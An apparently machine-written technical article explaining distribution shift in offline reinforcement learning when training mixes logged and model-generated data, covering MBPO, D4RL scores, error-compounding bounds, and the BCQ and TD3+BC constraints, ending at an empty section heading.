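# Distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning on mixed real and model-generated data, and how BCQ, CQL and related conservative methods handle it

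## Offline reinforcement learning and training on mixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. In its usual online form, the program acts, records what follows, adjusts, and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn to act well using only a fixed log of past interaction, such as a robot's recorded movements or the treatment histories of hospital patients.

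Many offline methods fit a predictive model to the recorded interactions, use it to generate more, and train on both kinds of data. A learner tends to overestimate the value of whatever its data covers poorly, and generated data can be wrong in those same places. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the learner close to recorded actions, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Both modify a standard learning loop, which needs explaining first.

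### Returns, policies and the Q-function

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines with six parts: a set of states s, a set of actions a, dynamics T(s′ | s, a) that give the probability of each next state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot common in this literature, the state lists joint positions and velocities, the action sets three motors, and the reward grows with forward speed.

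One step of interaction yields a transition (s, a, r, s′), and a chain of transitions makes a trajectory. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the goal is a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. Discounting makes late rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At that setting the learner looks ahead roughly 100 steps, since 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

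Most of the methods here work through the Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here s′ comes from the dynamics, a′ comes from the policy, and E is the average over both. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side using the current estimate of Q, then replaces that estimate with the result. If the states and actions fit in a table and the dynamics are known, repeated backups converge to the true Q^π from any starting point, because each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

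Robots have continuous states and unknown dynamics, so a neural network replaces the table and single recorded transitions replace the average over next states. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target for one estimate contains another estimate, and any error in the second carries over to the first. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, and the network estimates Q(s′, a′) as 50 when the true value is 40. The target is then 50.5 instead of 40.6, so 9.9 of the 10 points of error pass back to the estimate for the earlier state.

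An actor-critic algorithm keeps two networks, a critic for Q and an actor for the policy, and alternates between two steps. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write them for a fixed dataset D in roughly this form:

- **Policy evaluation.** Adjust Q to minimise the average of [r + γQ_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² over the transitions in D, where a′ is a sample from the current policy.
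- **Policy improvement.** Adjust π to maximise the average of Q(s, a) over the states in D, where a is a sample from π.

In deep learning, each step is a few gradient updates, and the loop runs many thousands of times. The version that appears most often below is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Q-learning has no actor and uses the highest-valued action to compute the target.

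In the evaluation step, the action a comes from the log and the next action a′ comes from the policy. If the policy selects actions that the log lacks, the target depends on Q-values that no recorded transition has corrected. This mismatch between the policy's actions and the logged ones is one form of distribution shift.

### A fixed dataset and no way to test a guess

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset without collecting new data. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC also reuse old data, storing past transitions in a replay buffer and training on them long after the policy has changed, but they keep collecting more. Levine and colleagues describe a small change that makes Q-learning offline: filling the buffer with the recorded data and setting the number of new steps to zero. The algorithm then has only the dataset D. The policy or mix of policies that collected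 D is called the behaviour policy, and often nobody can write it down.

When an online learner overestimates an action's value, its policy tries the action, the reward is lower than predicted, and the next round of evaluation lowers the estimate. Kumar and colleagues point out that an offline learner has no such correction. Its overestimates can persist, and policy improvement favors the overestimated actions because it selects those with the highest estimated value.

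Copying the log would avoid the problem, but the learner would never do better than the log. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about courses of action that the data does not show. A policy for treating patients can improve on the physicians in the records only by sometimes choosing differently, and the records don't show the outcomes of those choices. If D has no transitions from the rewarding parts of the state space, the learner may have no way of finding them, whatever algorithm it uses.

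### Fitting a dynamics model

Generated data comes from a dynamics model, a network trained to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The usual design follows *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019). The network takes (s, a) as input and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward and for each coordinate of the next state. These define a Gaussian distribution with no correlations between coordinates.

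Training is by maximum likelihood: it adjusts the network until the predicted Gaussians give the recorded outcomes as high a probability as possible. For one coordinate with recorded value y, this is the same as minimising

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

A larger σ reduces the penalty for a prediction error but increases the second term, so training moves σ close to the typical error for that kind of input. This is ordinary supervised learning on D, with (s, a) as input and (s′, r) as label, and it needs no Bellman backup or policy.

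A single network of this kind captures noise in the environment, but its σ is a poor guide to how little data there was near a given input. Janner and colleagues therefore train a bootstrap ensemble of several networks, each on its own random resample of the data. The networks should agree in regions with many recorded transitions and have room to diverge in regions with few. For each prediction, the algorithm picks one network at random, so successive steps of one trajectory may come from different networks.

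### The MBPO recipe

The idea of training on model output is much older than deep learning. In Dyna-Q, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains it, the learner updates its Q-function on a real transition, updates its model on the same transition, and then makes extra Q-updates on transitions from the model. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the 2019 algorithm of Janner and colleagues, scales this up to neural networks and short trajectories. They built it for online learning. Carried over to a fixed dataset, it runs as follows:

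1. Fit the ensemble to D.
2. Pick a real state at random from D.
3. Choose an action with the rollout policy, sample a reward and next state from the model, and repeat from the new state until the trajectory has k steps.
4. Store the k transitions in a second dataset, D_model.
5. Assemble a training batch, taking each item from D with probability f and from D_model with probability 1 − f.
6. Update the critic and the actor on the batch, then return to step 2.

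A trajectory generated in this way is a rollout, and Janner and colleagues call it a branched rollout because it starts from a real state in the recorded data. Branching allows the rollout to be much shorter than the task. Their benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps. A rollout from the starting position would need hundreds of predictions to reach the later parts of a task, and errors would accumulate along the way. A branched rollout can start in those later parts and run for only a few steps. Dyna is the special case in which the rollout lasts one step (k = 1).

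The rollout policy in step 3 is usually the policy being trained. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues), which combines CQL with model-generated data, also allows a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The definition of f in step 5 comes from the same paper. f, which some papers write as η, sets the share of real data in each batch, regardless of the relative sizes of the real and generated datasets. At f = 1 the learner does model-free training on D, and at f = 0 it trains only on generated transitions.

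With a log of 200,000 transitions and a run of one million batches of 256, each recorded transition enters a batch about 1,280 times at f = 1 and about 64 times at f = 0.05. Even at f = 0, the real data still affects training indirectly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) observes that, in the online algorithm, the real data determines where the model is accurate and supplies the states from which rollouts start.

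Descriptions of MBPO differ on what its training batches contain. The pseudocode of Janner and colleagues updates the policy on model-generated data alone. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), which examines cases where MBPO fails, describes training both the actor and the critic on a mix of real and generated transitions. The offline methods based on MBPO also use mixed batches.

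MBPO's online results explain why later methods adopted its approach. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that SAC reached in 3 million. Some of that gain could have come from more frequent updates, since MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, far more than is usual without a model. To test this, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on the hopper with a similar number of updates and no generated data. It learned slightly faster than ordinary SAC but did not match MBPO, so the generated transitions also contributed to the gain.

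Those experiments, however, used online MBPO, which keeps collecting real data and refitting its model. If the policy drifts into a region where the model is wrong, it soon collects real data there. An offline method fits its model only once, to a fixed dataset.

### Why add generated data at all

The argument for using generated data despite that handicap is that a model-free learner trains its Q-function only at the states in the log. Yu and colleagues argue that this can make the learner overly conservative, because it has little basis for valuing a state that the log never visits, even one close to states in the log. Rollouts add training points at such states. Since they normally follow the current policy, they also shift the data from the states that the behaviour policy visited towards those that the current policy would reach. *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) gives the same reason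 for generating data, which is to add diversity where the log is narrow. It also notes the same drawback, that inaccuracies compound over long rollouts until the generated transitions are unrealistic.

A generated transition may contain a new state and action, but its outcome is the model's unmeasured extrapolation from D. If the dynamics are smooth and D is reasonably dense, the extrapolation can be very good, and the learner gains usable experience that D lacks. Otherwise, the learner trains on errors with the same weight as on measured outcomes, unless the algorithm distinguishes between them.

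### D4RL and the normalised score

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released a collection of fixed datasets, each with a simulator for testing the finished policy. The tasks include mazes, a robotic hand and a kitchen, but work on generated data leans on three simulated walking robots: the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah. For each robot the datasets differ in who collected them:

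- **random**: a policy with random, untrained weights;
- **medium**: a SAC policy whose training stopped early, recorded for one million steps;
- **medium-replay**: everything in the replay buffer up to the moment when training reached the medium level;
- **medium-expert**: equal parts of expert data and data from a weaker policy;
- **expert**: an expert policy alone.

In the 2020 release, the hopper's medium-replay set has 200,920 transitions, while its medium-expert set has two million. Many papers leave out the expert type. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats the other four types on three robots, 12 datasets in all, as the standard set. Learners benefit on the mixed types from what D4RL's designers call stitching, which means combining a trajectory from A to B with another from B to C to form a route from A to C that no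 single recorded trajectory covers.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, D4RL converts returns to a normalised score:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100, though some fall outside that range. On the hopper task, the reference expert is a SAC agent trained online, with a return of about 3,234. When Fu and colleagues trained SAC on the fixed hopper-medium data instead, it scored 0.8. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 29.0 on the same data. These figures are from 2020, but they show how badly an algorithm that works online can do when it can't try actions and observe the results.

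Two features of D4RL affect how well its scores generalize. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explore random environments in depth, and these are presumably harder for a dynamics model to predict. Its simulator also makes it tempting to tune methods online. D4RL's designers set aside separate tasks for tuning, but Yu and colleagues report that researchers using model-based offline methods fairly often choose settings by running policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

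D4RL remains the most widely used benchmark, according to *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), although newer collections add image-based and goal-directed tasks. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated D4RL's maze, hand and kitchen data because the originals depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains. For the walking robots, they released new datasets with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times the D4RL reference on halfcheetah and 1.49 times on walker2d. Behavioural cloning scores 94.5 on Minari's medium data for the hopper, but this cannot be compared with the 29.0 from 2020 because the data and the scoring scale are both different.

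## Where distribution shift comes from when generated data is added

The critic trains towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). In a logged transition, r and s′ come from the environment, so only the next action a′ may be unfamiliar (action shift). In a rollout transition, r and s′ come from the dynamics model, so either may also be wrong (wrong labels), and s′ may be unlike any state in the log (state shift). The make-up of the batch determines how much each target counts, which can cause mixture shift. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

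### Action shift

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the network may never have been trained on the pair (s′, a′) in the target, because the current policy chose a′. The network's value for that pair then comes from fitting other pairs. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019), which introduced BCQ, calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

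"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration," the paper that introduced BCQ, traces extrapolation error to three causes. The log may have no data near the next state-action pair (s′, a′). If the environment is random, the log may have too few outcomes of an action to estimate how often each occurs. And because the loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, the fit can be poor at the actions the policy prefers even when the log contains some of them. Reweighting the loss can help with the third problem, but not where the pairs are missing.

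An example from their appendix has two states and two actions. Action a₁ earns 1 in state s₀, and everything else earns nothing. The log holds only the two transitions of optimal behaviour: a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁, and a₀ in s₁, which leads back. A kernel-based learner values an action by averaging over its recorded uses, giving more weight to nearby states. Each action has only one recorded use, so its value there carries over to every state. At γ = 0.99, a₁ gets about 50.3 and a₀ about 49.7. These values are correct for the recorded pairs, but they make the learner choose a₁ in s₁ forever, where it earns nothing.

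Extrapolation can make value estimates too low or too high, but maximisation favours the high ones. Suppose ten unlogged actions are all worth 40, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 47.7. A maximising policy picks the action with that highest estimate, and the target uses the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this overestimation can be useful in online learning, because it leads the policy to try actions whose values are uncertain.

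To see how much damage such errors do offline, they trained agents on fixed data from the hopper task. The algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action for each state. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second, with its own random initialisation, learned from it without ever acting:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for one million steps with heavy exploration noise, N(0, 0.5), and the second learned from everything it had stored.
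- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for one million steps on the same growing buffer, which the first agent filled using ordinary noise, N(0, 0.1).
- **Imitation.** A fully trained expert recorded one million transitions. The experts were the best five of 15 training runs.

Fujimoto and colleagues used five random seeds and tested the policy every 5,000 steps over ten noise-free episodes. They also compared the critic's estimates with the policy's actual returns from 100 recorded state-action pairs.

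The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and dataset. The second agent still did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The dataset contained the consequences of the first agent's mistakes but not the second's. In the imitation experiment, the second agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

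Fixed data does not always have this effect. DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, which are small enough for random behaviour to cover. Learning suffers when the data has gaps in coverage and the policy is free to enter them, so BCQ restricts the policy.

Generated data offers another remedy, since a rollout can take the policy's own action and predict its outcome. *MAD-TD* (2024) studies online learners that make many updates per real step and attributes their poor value estimates to a lack of data from the current policy. It addresses this by using model-generated data for just 5% of the critic's training data. In the offline setting, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared MBPO and SAC on two tasks, without any offline modifications, and MBPO did substantially better. The paper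 suggests that this is partly because the dynamics model is trained by supervised learning, which gives less noisy training signals than bootstrapping. Even so, the learner still relies on extrapolation for untried actions, now from the dynamics model instead of the Q-network.

### State shift

With real data alone, only the action in the Bellman target can be unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues observe that the Bellman backup "never queries the Q-function on out-of-distribution states", because every next state s′ in the log was reached during data collection. If the log consists of whole trajectories, nearly every s′ is also the starting state of the next transition, so Q is updated there for at least one action. The finished policy may still reach unfamiliar states when it acts, but its training targets never depended on Q-values in those states.

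Rollouts remove this protection. Suppose a rollout starts from a recorded state s₀ and the model predicts ŝ₁. The target for the first step uses Q(ŝ₁, a′), but the log may contain nothing like ŝ₁. If the rollout continues, the next generated transition starts from ŝ₁, so Q is updated there, but towards a target that depends on another model prediction. Q may never be updated at the last state of a rollout, and Sims and colleagues found that these missing updates can ruin training even when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

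Some of this shift is intentional. A rollout can reach a state that is possible in the real environment but missing from the log, such as the hopper moving slightly faster than before, and a good value estimate there is useful. A rollout can also reach a state that the real robot could never be in. The value of that state is not needed to choose actions in the real environment, but training still uses it to compute the targets for earlier states.

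### Wrong labels

The target for a generated transition is r̂ + γQ(ŝ′, a′), where r̂ and ŝ′ are the model's predicted reward and next state. If these predictions are wrong, the target would be wrong even with a perfect Q-function. A reward prediction that is 0.1 too high raises the target by 0.1. An error in the next state can have a much larger effect. If the model predicts that the hopper lands upright, in a state with value 60, when it would really stumble into a state with value 10, the target is 49.5 too high at γ = 0.99. Reward predictions can also be wrong because of how the model is trained. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* found that a mismatch in scale between state and reward targets suppresses reward learning.

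Errors then compound, because each prediction is the input to the next. Let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state and action (the total variation distance). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that after t steps the model's distribution over states overlaps the true one by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed overlap is 95% after 5 steps, 37% after 100, and nearly zero after 1,000.

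The standard bound on return error turns δ into a statement about value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002 as the simulation lemma. For rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of at most ε, and any fixed policy π, it states that

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where V^π(s) is the expected return from s in the real environment and V̂^π(s) is the expected return in the model.

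A lemma in the MOPO paper of Yu and colleagues separates the two parts of the squared factor. Its proof considers following π in the model and then switching to the real dynamics, with the switch coming one step later each time. The intermediate terms cancel, and the difference between π's return in the model and its real return is γ times a sum over the states and actions that π visits in the model. Each term is the gap between the expected value of the model's next state and that of the real next state.

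- **The value at stake in one step.** At worst, the misplaced probability δ swaps a worthless future for the best possible one, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). One gap is therefore at most δ/(1 − γ).
- **The number of steps.** Discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Multiplying the two gives δ/(1 − γ)². A reward error adds only its own size at each step, so it is multiplied only by the second factor.

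Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is loose when γ is close to 1. Its proof counts another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. When rewards are exact, their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), which is the smallest possible. The worst case is an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, paired with a model that wrongly moves to a state with zero reward with probability δ per step.

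| γ | Highest possible return | δ | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

Even the tight bound allows a model that is 99% right at every step to misjudge a policy by half the possible return.

How well this describes real rollouts is debatable. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes the idea that model-based learning is especially prone to compounding. It describes error accumulation as linear in the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is the best that methods learning from single transitions can generally achieve, and notes that popular model-free methods often have a quadratic dependence. This is compatible with the standard bound, which is also linear, γδ/(1 − γ), when expressed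 as a fraction of the highest possible return. The paper suggests that the problem may be the one-step error itself, because practical models do not keep δ as small as the theory requires.

If a simulated robot's true next state is a single point, a prediction that misses it by a millimetre has δ = 1, and the bound is useless. The MOPO paper offers an alternative that measures the distance between the predicted and true states. It requires the value function to change smoothly from state to state, which Yu and colleagues consider generally impossible to verify in this setting.

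Another difficulty is that δ covers every state and action, while an offline learner can measure its model's error only on the log. Janner and colleagues therefore split the error in two: ε_m, the model's error on the data-collecting policy's states, and ε_π, the distance between that policy and the new one. The main term of their bound is

2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward. Take r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and a model with no error at all on the logged distribution. A policy change of just ε_π = 0.01 makes this term 396, though no return can exceed 100. Janner and colleagues regard the analysis as too pessimistic and measured the effect directly. They trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on policies increasingly different from that one. The model's error did rise with the difference, but more slowly when it had more training data. A larger log thus improves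 predictions for nearby policies as well as for the one that collected it.

### How the policy finds the model's errors

The bound covers any fixed policy, but policy improvement searches for policies with high returns in the model, and a policy can get a high return by benefiting from the model's errors, which is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the model but lower in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and models in which all policies score the same.

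The proof compares the directions in which a small policy change raises the return in the model and in the environment. Unless these directions agree everywhere, some small change raises the return in the model but lowers it in the environment. This is true even among near-optimal policies. The reversals may be tiny, however. By the paper's rule of thumb, they are at most about δ/(1 − γ)², which is 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99.

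*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from 31 tasks that training finds harmful changes, which a proof that they exist does not show. The experiments used DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on rollouts from a learned model, in a design much like the concurrent experiment of Fujimoto and colleagues. An "active" agent collected data as it learned. A "tandem" agent received the same training batches in the same order but started from different random weights, and a "passive" agent had the active agent's complete data from the start.

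The two offline agents generally did worse than the active one, although the passive agent learned faster on some tasks. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The states along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. The offline policies had moved to states where the model had little data, and nothing corrected them. Chen and colleagues also gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's model throughout training. It still did slightly worse on a hopper task and considerably worse on a four-legged robot, so a worse model was only part of the cause. The gap largely closed when the passive agent could collect real transitions with its own policy, equal to about 10% of the data, but an offline learner cannot collect new data.

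### Mixture shift

Training on both kinds of data adds a problem that neither has alone. In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues write the distribution of state-action pairs in a mixed batch as

d_f(s, a) = f·d(s, a) + (1 − f)·d_model(s, a)

where d is the distribution of the log and d_model that of the rollouts. The log reflects the behaviour policy. The rollouts reflect the rollout policy, but in the model's version of the environment and starting from logged states. The mixture therefore matches neither the behaviour policy nor the new policy acting in the real environment.

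This matters wherever real and generated targets disagree. The critic minimises a squared error, so at any one pair the best fit is the average of the targets, weighted by how often each kind appears. Take a pair with density 0.01 in the log and 0.09 in the rollouts, a real target of 10 and a generated target of 14. With f = 0.5, the real data has weight

0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.1

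and the fitted value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6. Half of every batch is real, yet the model almost completely determines the value of this pair. For the two sources to count equally here, f would have to be 0.9, and at f = 0.05 the fitted value is 13.98. If the densities were the other way round, f = 0.5 would give 10.4. A single setting of f thus produces very different mixtures across the state space, and the model has most influence where real data is thin. A neural network blurs this arithmetic by sharing what it learns between neighboring pairs, but the pull is in the same direction.

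The weights also change during training. COMBO adds new rollouts at every iteration, so when the rollouts follow the current policy, d_model changes with the policy while d stays fixed. Suppose the policy comes to visit the pair above less often, and the pair's density in the rollouts falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The fitted value drops from 13.6 to 12, although neither target has changed and there is no new information about the pair. Bootstrapping then spreads the change to earlier states.

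The two targets also differ in the kind of error they contain. A recorded reward and next state are draws from the true environment, so their errors are random and average out. Kumar and colleagues bound the resulting error in a backup by a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of times the log contains the state-action pair. Exact repeats are rare in a continuous state space, so nearby data has to serve instead. The error in a generated target is mostly bias, which more rollouts don't remove. If the model predicts 14 and the true value is 10, the average will still converge to 14. The model also learned from the same log, so if the few recorded outcomes of an action were better than average, the rollouts will be too.

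The bias in a generated target can still be a smaller problem than the noise in a real one. Suppose the real target averages n recordings, each with a standard deviation of σ, and the generated target has a bias of 4. If σ is 4 and there is only one recording, the typical error is the same for both, and weighting them equally minimises the expected squared error. With 16 recordings, the best weight on the real data is 0.94. The weight of 0.1 in the example would be ideal only if the real target had a standard error of 12. The batch recipe doesn't account for this tradeoff, since its weights depend on f and on how often the pair appears in each source.

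Fujimoto and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, a single recorded transition gives the exact outcome for that state-action pair. The simulated walking robots in D4RL are essentially deterministic, so generated outcomes can add information only for state-action pairs missing from the log.

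## Constraining the policy to familiar actions: BCQ

BCQ keeps the policy away from state-action pairs that are missing from the logged data. Generated data has the most to add for those same pairs, so BCQ's constraint conflicts with the purpose of generating it. Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ for real data alone, and it is easiest to understand in that setting before considering generated data.

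### How BCQ chooses an action

The actor in an ordinary actor-critic algorithm can output any action. BCQ instead draws several candidate actions that resemble the logged ones, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this restriction to "plausible dataset-like actions" as the important idea and the exact architecture as secondary.

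The candidates come from a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model made of two networks. The encoder takes a logged state and action and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian. The decoder takes the same state and a random vector z from that Gaussian, and outputs a reconstructed action ã. Training minimises

(a − ã)² + w · KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1))

where w is a fixed weight. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises Gaussians that differ from the standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, BCQ can therefore do without the encoder. It draws z from the standard Gaussian, and the decoder turns z and the state into an action like those logged in similar states. Fujimoto and colleagues also clip each coordinate of z to between −0.5 and 0.5, to keep the decoder from straying beyond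 the actions it has seen. Call the resulting sampler G(s).

A perturbation network ξ then shifts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension. Its training maximises Q₁(s, a + ξ(s, a)) for actions a from G(s), which gives the policy access to slightly better actions without a huge number of samples. The policy is

π(s) = the âᵢ with the highest Q₁(s, âᵢ), where âᵢ = aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) and a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s)

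with n = 10. Q₁ is one of two critics, which start from different random weights and train towards the same target:

y = r + γ · maxᵢ [λ · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

Here both critics score the candidates for the next state, (s′, âᵢ), and λ = 0.75. The weighted value equals the critics' average minus a quarter of the gap between them. If the critics' estimates for one action are 60 and 40, its weighted value is 45. An action with estimates of 48 and 46 gets 46.5, so it is chosen despite its lower average. Disagreement between critics is a rough sign of sparse data, so the target favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

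Taking the best of ten still favours overestimates. In the earlier example, where ten actions were all worth 40 and the errors had a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate averaged 47.7. Combining two critics in this way, with independent errors of that size, would lower that average only to about 44. Most of the protection has to come from using candidates similar to the logged actions, where the critics' errors should be smaller.

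The settings n and Φ determine where BCQ falls between imitation and Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it only imitates the logged actions. With very many samples and a Φ as wide as the action range, it can pick any action, as in ordinary Q-learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data for the Hopper task, returns fell and the value estimates became less stable.

They tested BCQ on the three experiments where DDPG had failed, and on a fourth with 100,000 transitions from a noisy expert, which acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all four. It clearly beat the noisy expert, and another method outperformed it only on clean expert data, where behavioural cloning did best. They also replaced the generative model with an ensemble of four or ten critics and trained the policy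 to choose actions on which the critics agreed. The value estimates stayed stable, but the policy did not stick to the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

However, the constraint works only if the autoencoder proposes familiar actions. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on the halfcheetah after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had begun to propose unfamiliar actions. Adding generated data can directly cause the autoencoder to do this.

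### The theorem behind the constraint

BCQ's theoretical support concerns a simpler case, with finitely many states and actions and a table in place of the networks. Take a batch B of transitions, and build an artificial environment from it in which each next state is as likely as its frequency in B. An action missing from B leads to a terminal state, with whatever value the table started with as its reward. Q-learning on B finds the optimal values for this artificial environment. For a policy π, the extrapolation error at (s, a) is the difference between its true value and its value in the artificial environment:

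ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B^π(s, a)

Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if every state-action pair it visits is in the batch B. They prove that in a deterministic environment, a policy has zero extrapolation error on the pairs it visits, whatever the reward function, if and only if it is batch-constrained.

In the proof, ε(s, a) is the sum of two terms. One comes from the mismatch between the true and recorded next-state probabilities at (s, a), and the other is γ times the average error at the next step. If the probabilities match at every pair the policy visits, only the second term remains. Each further step multiplies the remaining error by γ again, so ε(s, a) must be zero. In a deterministic environment, recording a pair once is enough to make its probabilities match.

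The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment must be deterministic. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, three recordings of it cannot produce the right frequencies.
- For a batch-constrained policy to exist at all, the starting state must be in the batch, and the batch must be coherent. This means that every next state in it is either terminal or also the start of another recorded transition. Complete trajectories satisfy this, but a recording that stops at a time limit leaves a loose end.
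- The result is about a table, and does not carry over to neural networks.

Under these conditions, tabular BCQ restricts the maximum in the Q-learning target to actions recorded in s′. With suitable learning rates, it converges to the best batch-constrained policy. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch, though strictly this holds only if the batch contains every action of the behaviour policy. The restriction also prevents the failure in the earlier two-state example, where a kernel-based learner chose a₁ in s₁ forever. The batch contains only a₀ in s₁, so BCQ takes a₀ and recovers the optimal behaviour.

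### A version for discrete actions

If there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm doesn't need to sample them. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a classifier G(a | s) to predict the logged action and then allow only the actions with

G(a | s) / max G(· | s) > τ

where τ = 0.3. The policy takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. If the log contains action A 60 times in some state, B 38 times and C twice, the ratios are 1, 0.63 and 0.03, so the policy may choose A or B. Setting τ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and τ = 1 gives imitation. The perturbation network is no longer necessary.

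On nine Atari games, with 10 million transitions per game from one partly trained agent, this version beat every other method in the comparison. On most of the games, though, it only matched the data-collecting agent run without exploration noise. The paper describes the result as "something closer to robust imitation" than true reinforcement learning. A learner restricted to the logged actions can combine them in better ways, but a log from a single policy offers few combinations, so there is good reason to want more data.

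### TD3+BC, a simpler constraint

TD3+BC does without a generative model. It builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a behavioural cloning term to the policy update, which then maximises the average of

α · Q₁(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the logged pairs (s, a), in the notation of *SelfBC* (2024). The method also rescales the Q-term, so that one α can serve tasks with very different reward sizes, and normalises the states.

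This constraint is soft. If the logged action is 0.2, choosing 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.25, and the policy will still choose 0.7 if doing so raises α · Q₁ by more than that. The constraint also penalises distance from each logged action, whereas BCQ only requires an action to be plausible. If a state has logged actions at both 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty pulls a TD3+BC policy towards 0.5, even if nobody took that action. BCQ's autoencoder can propose either 0.2 or 0.8.

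### What generated data does to the constraint

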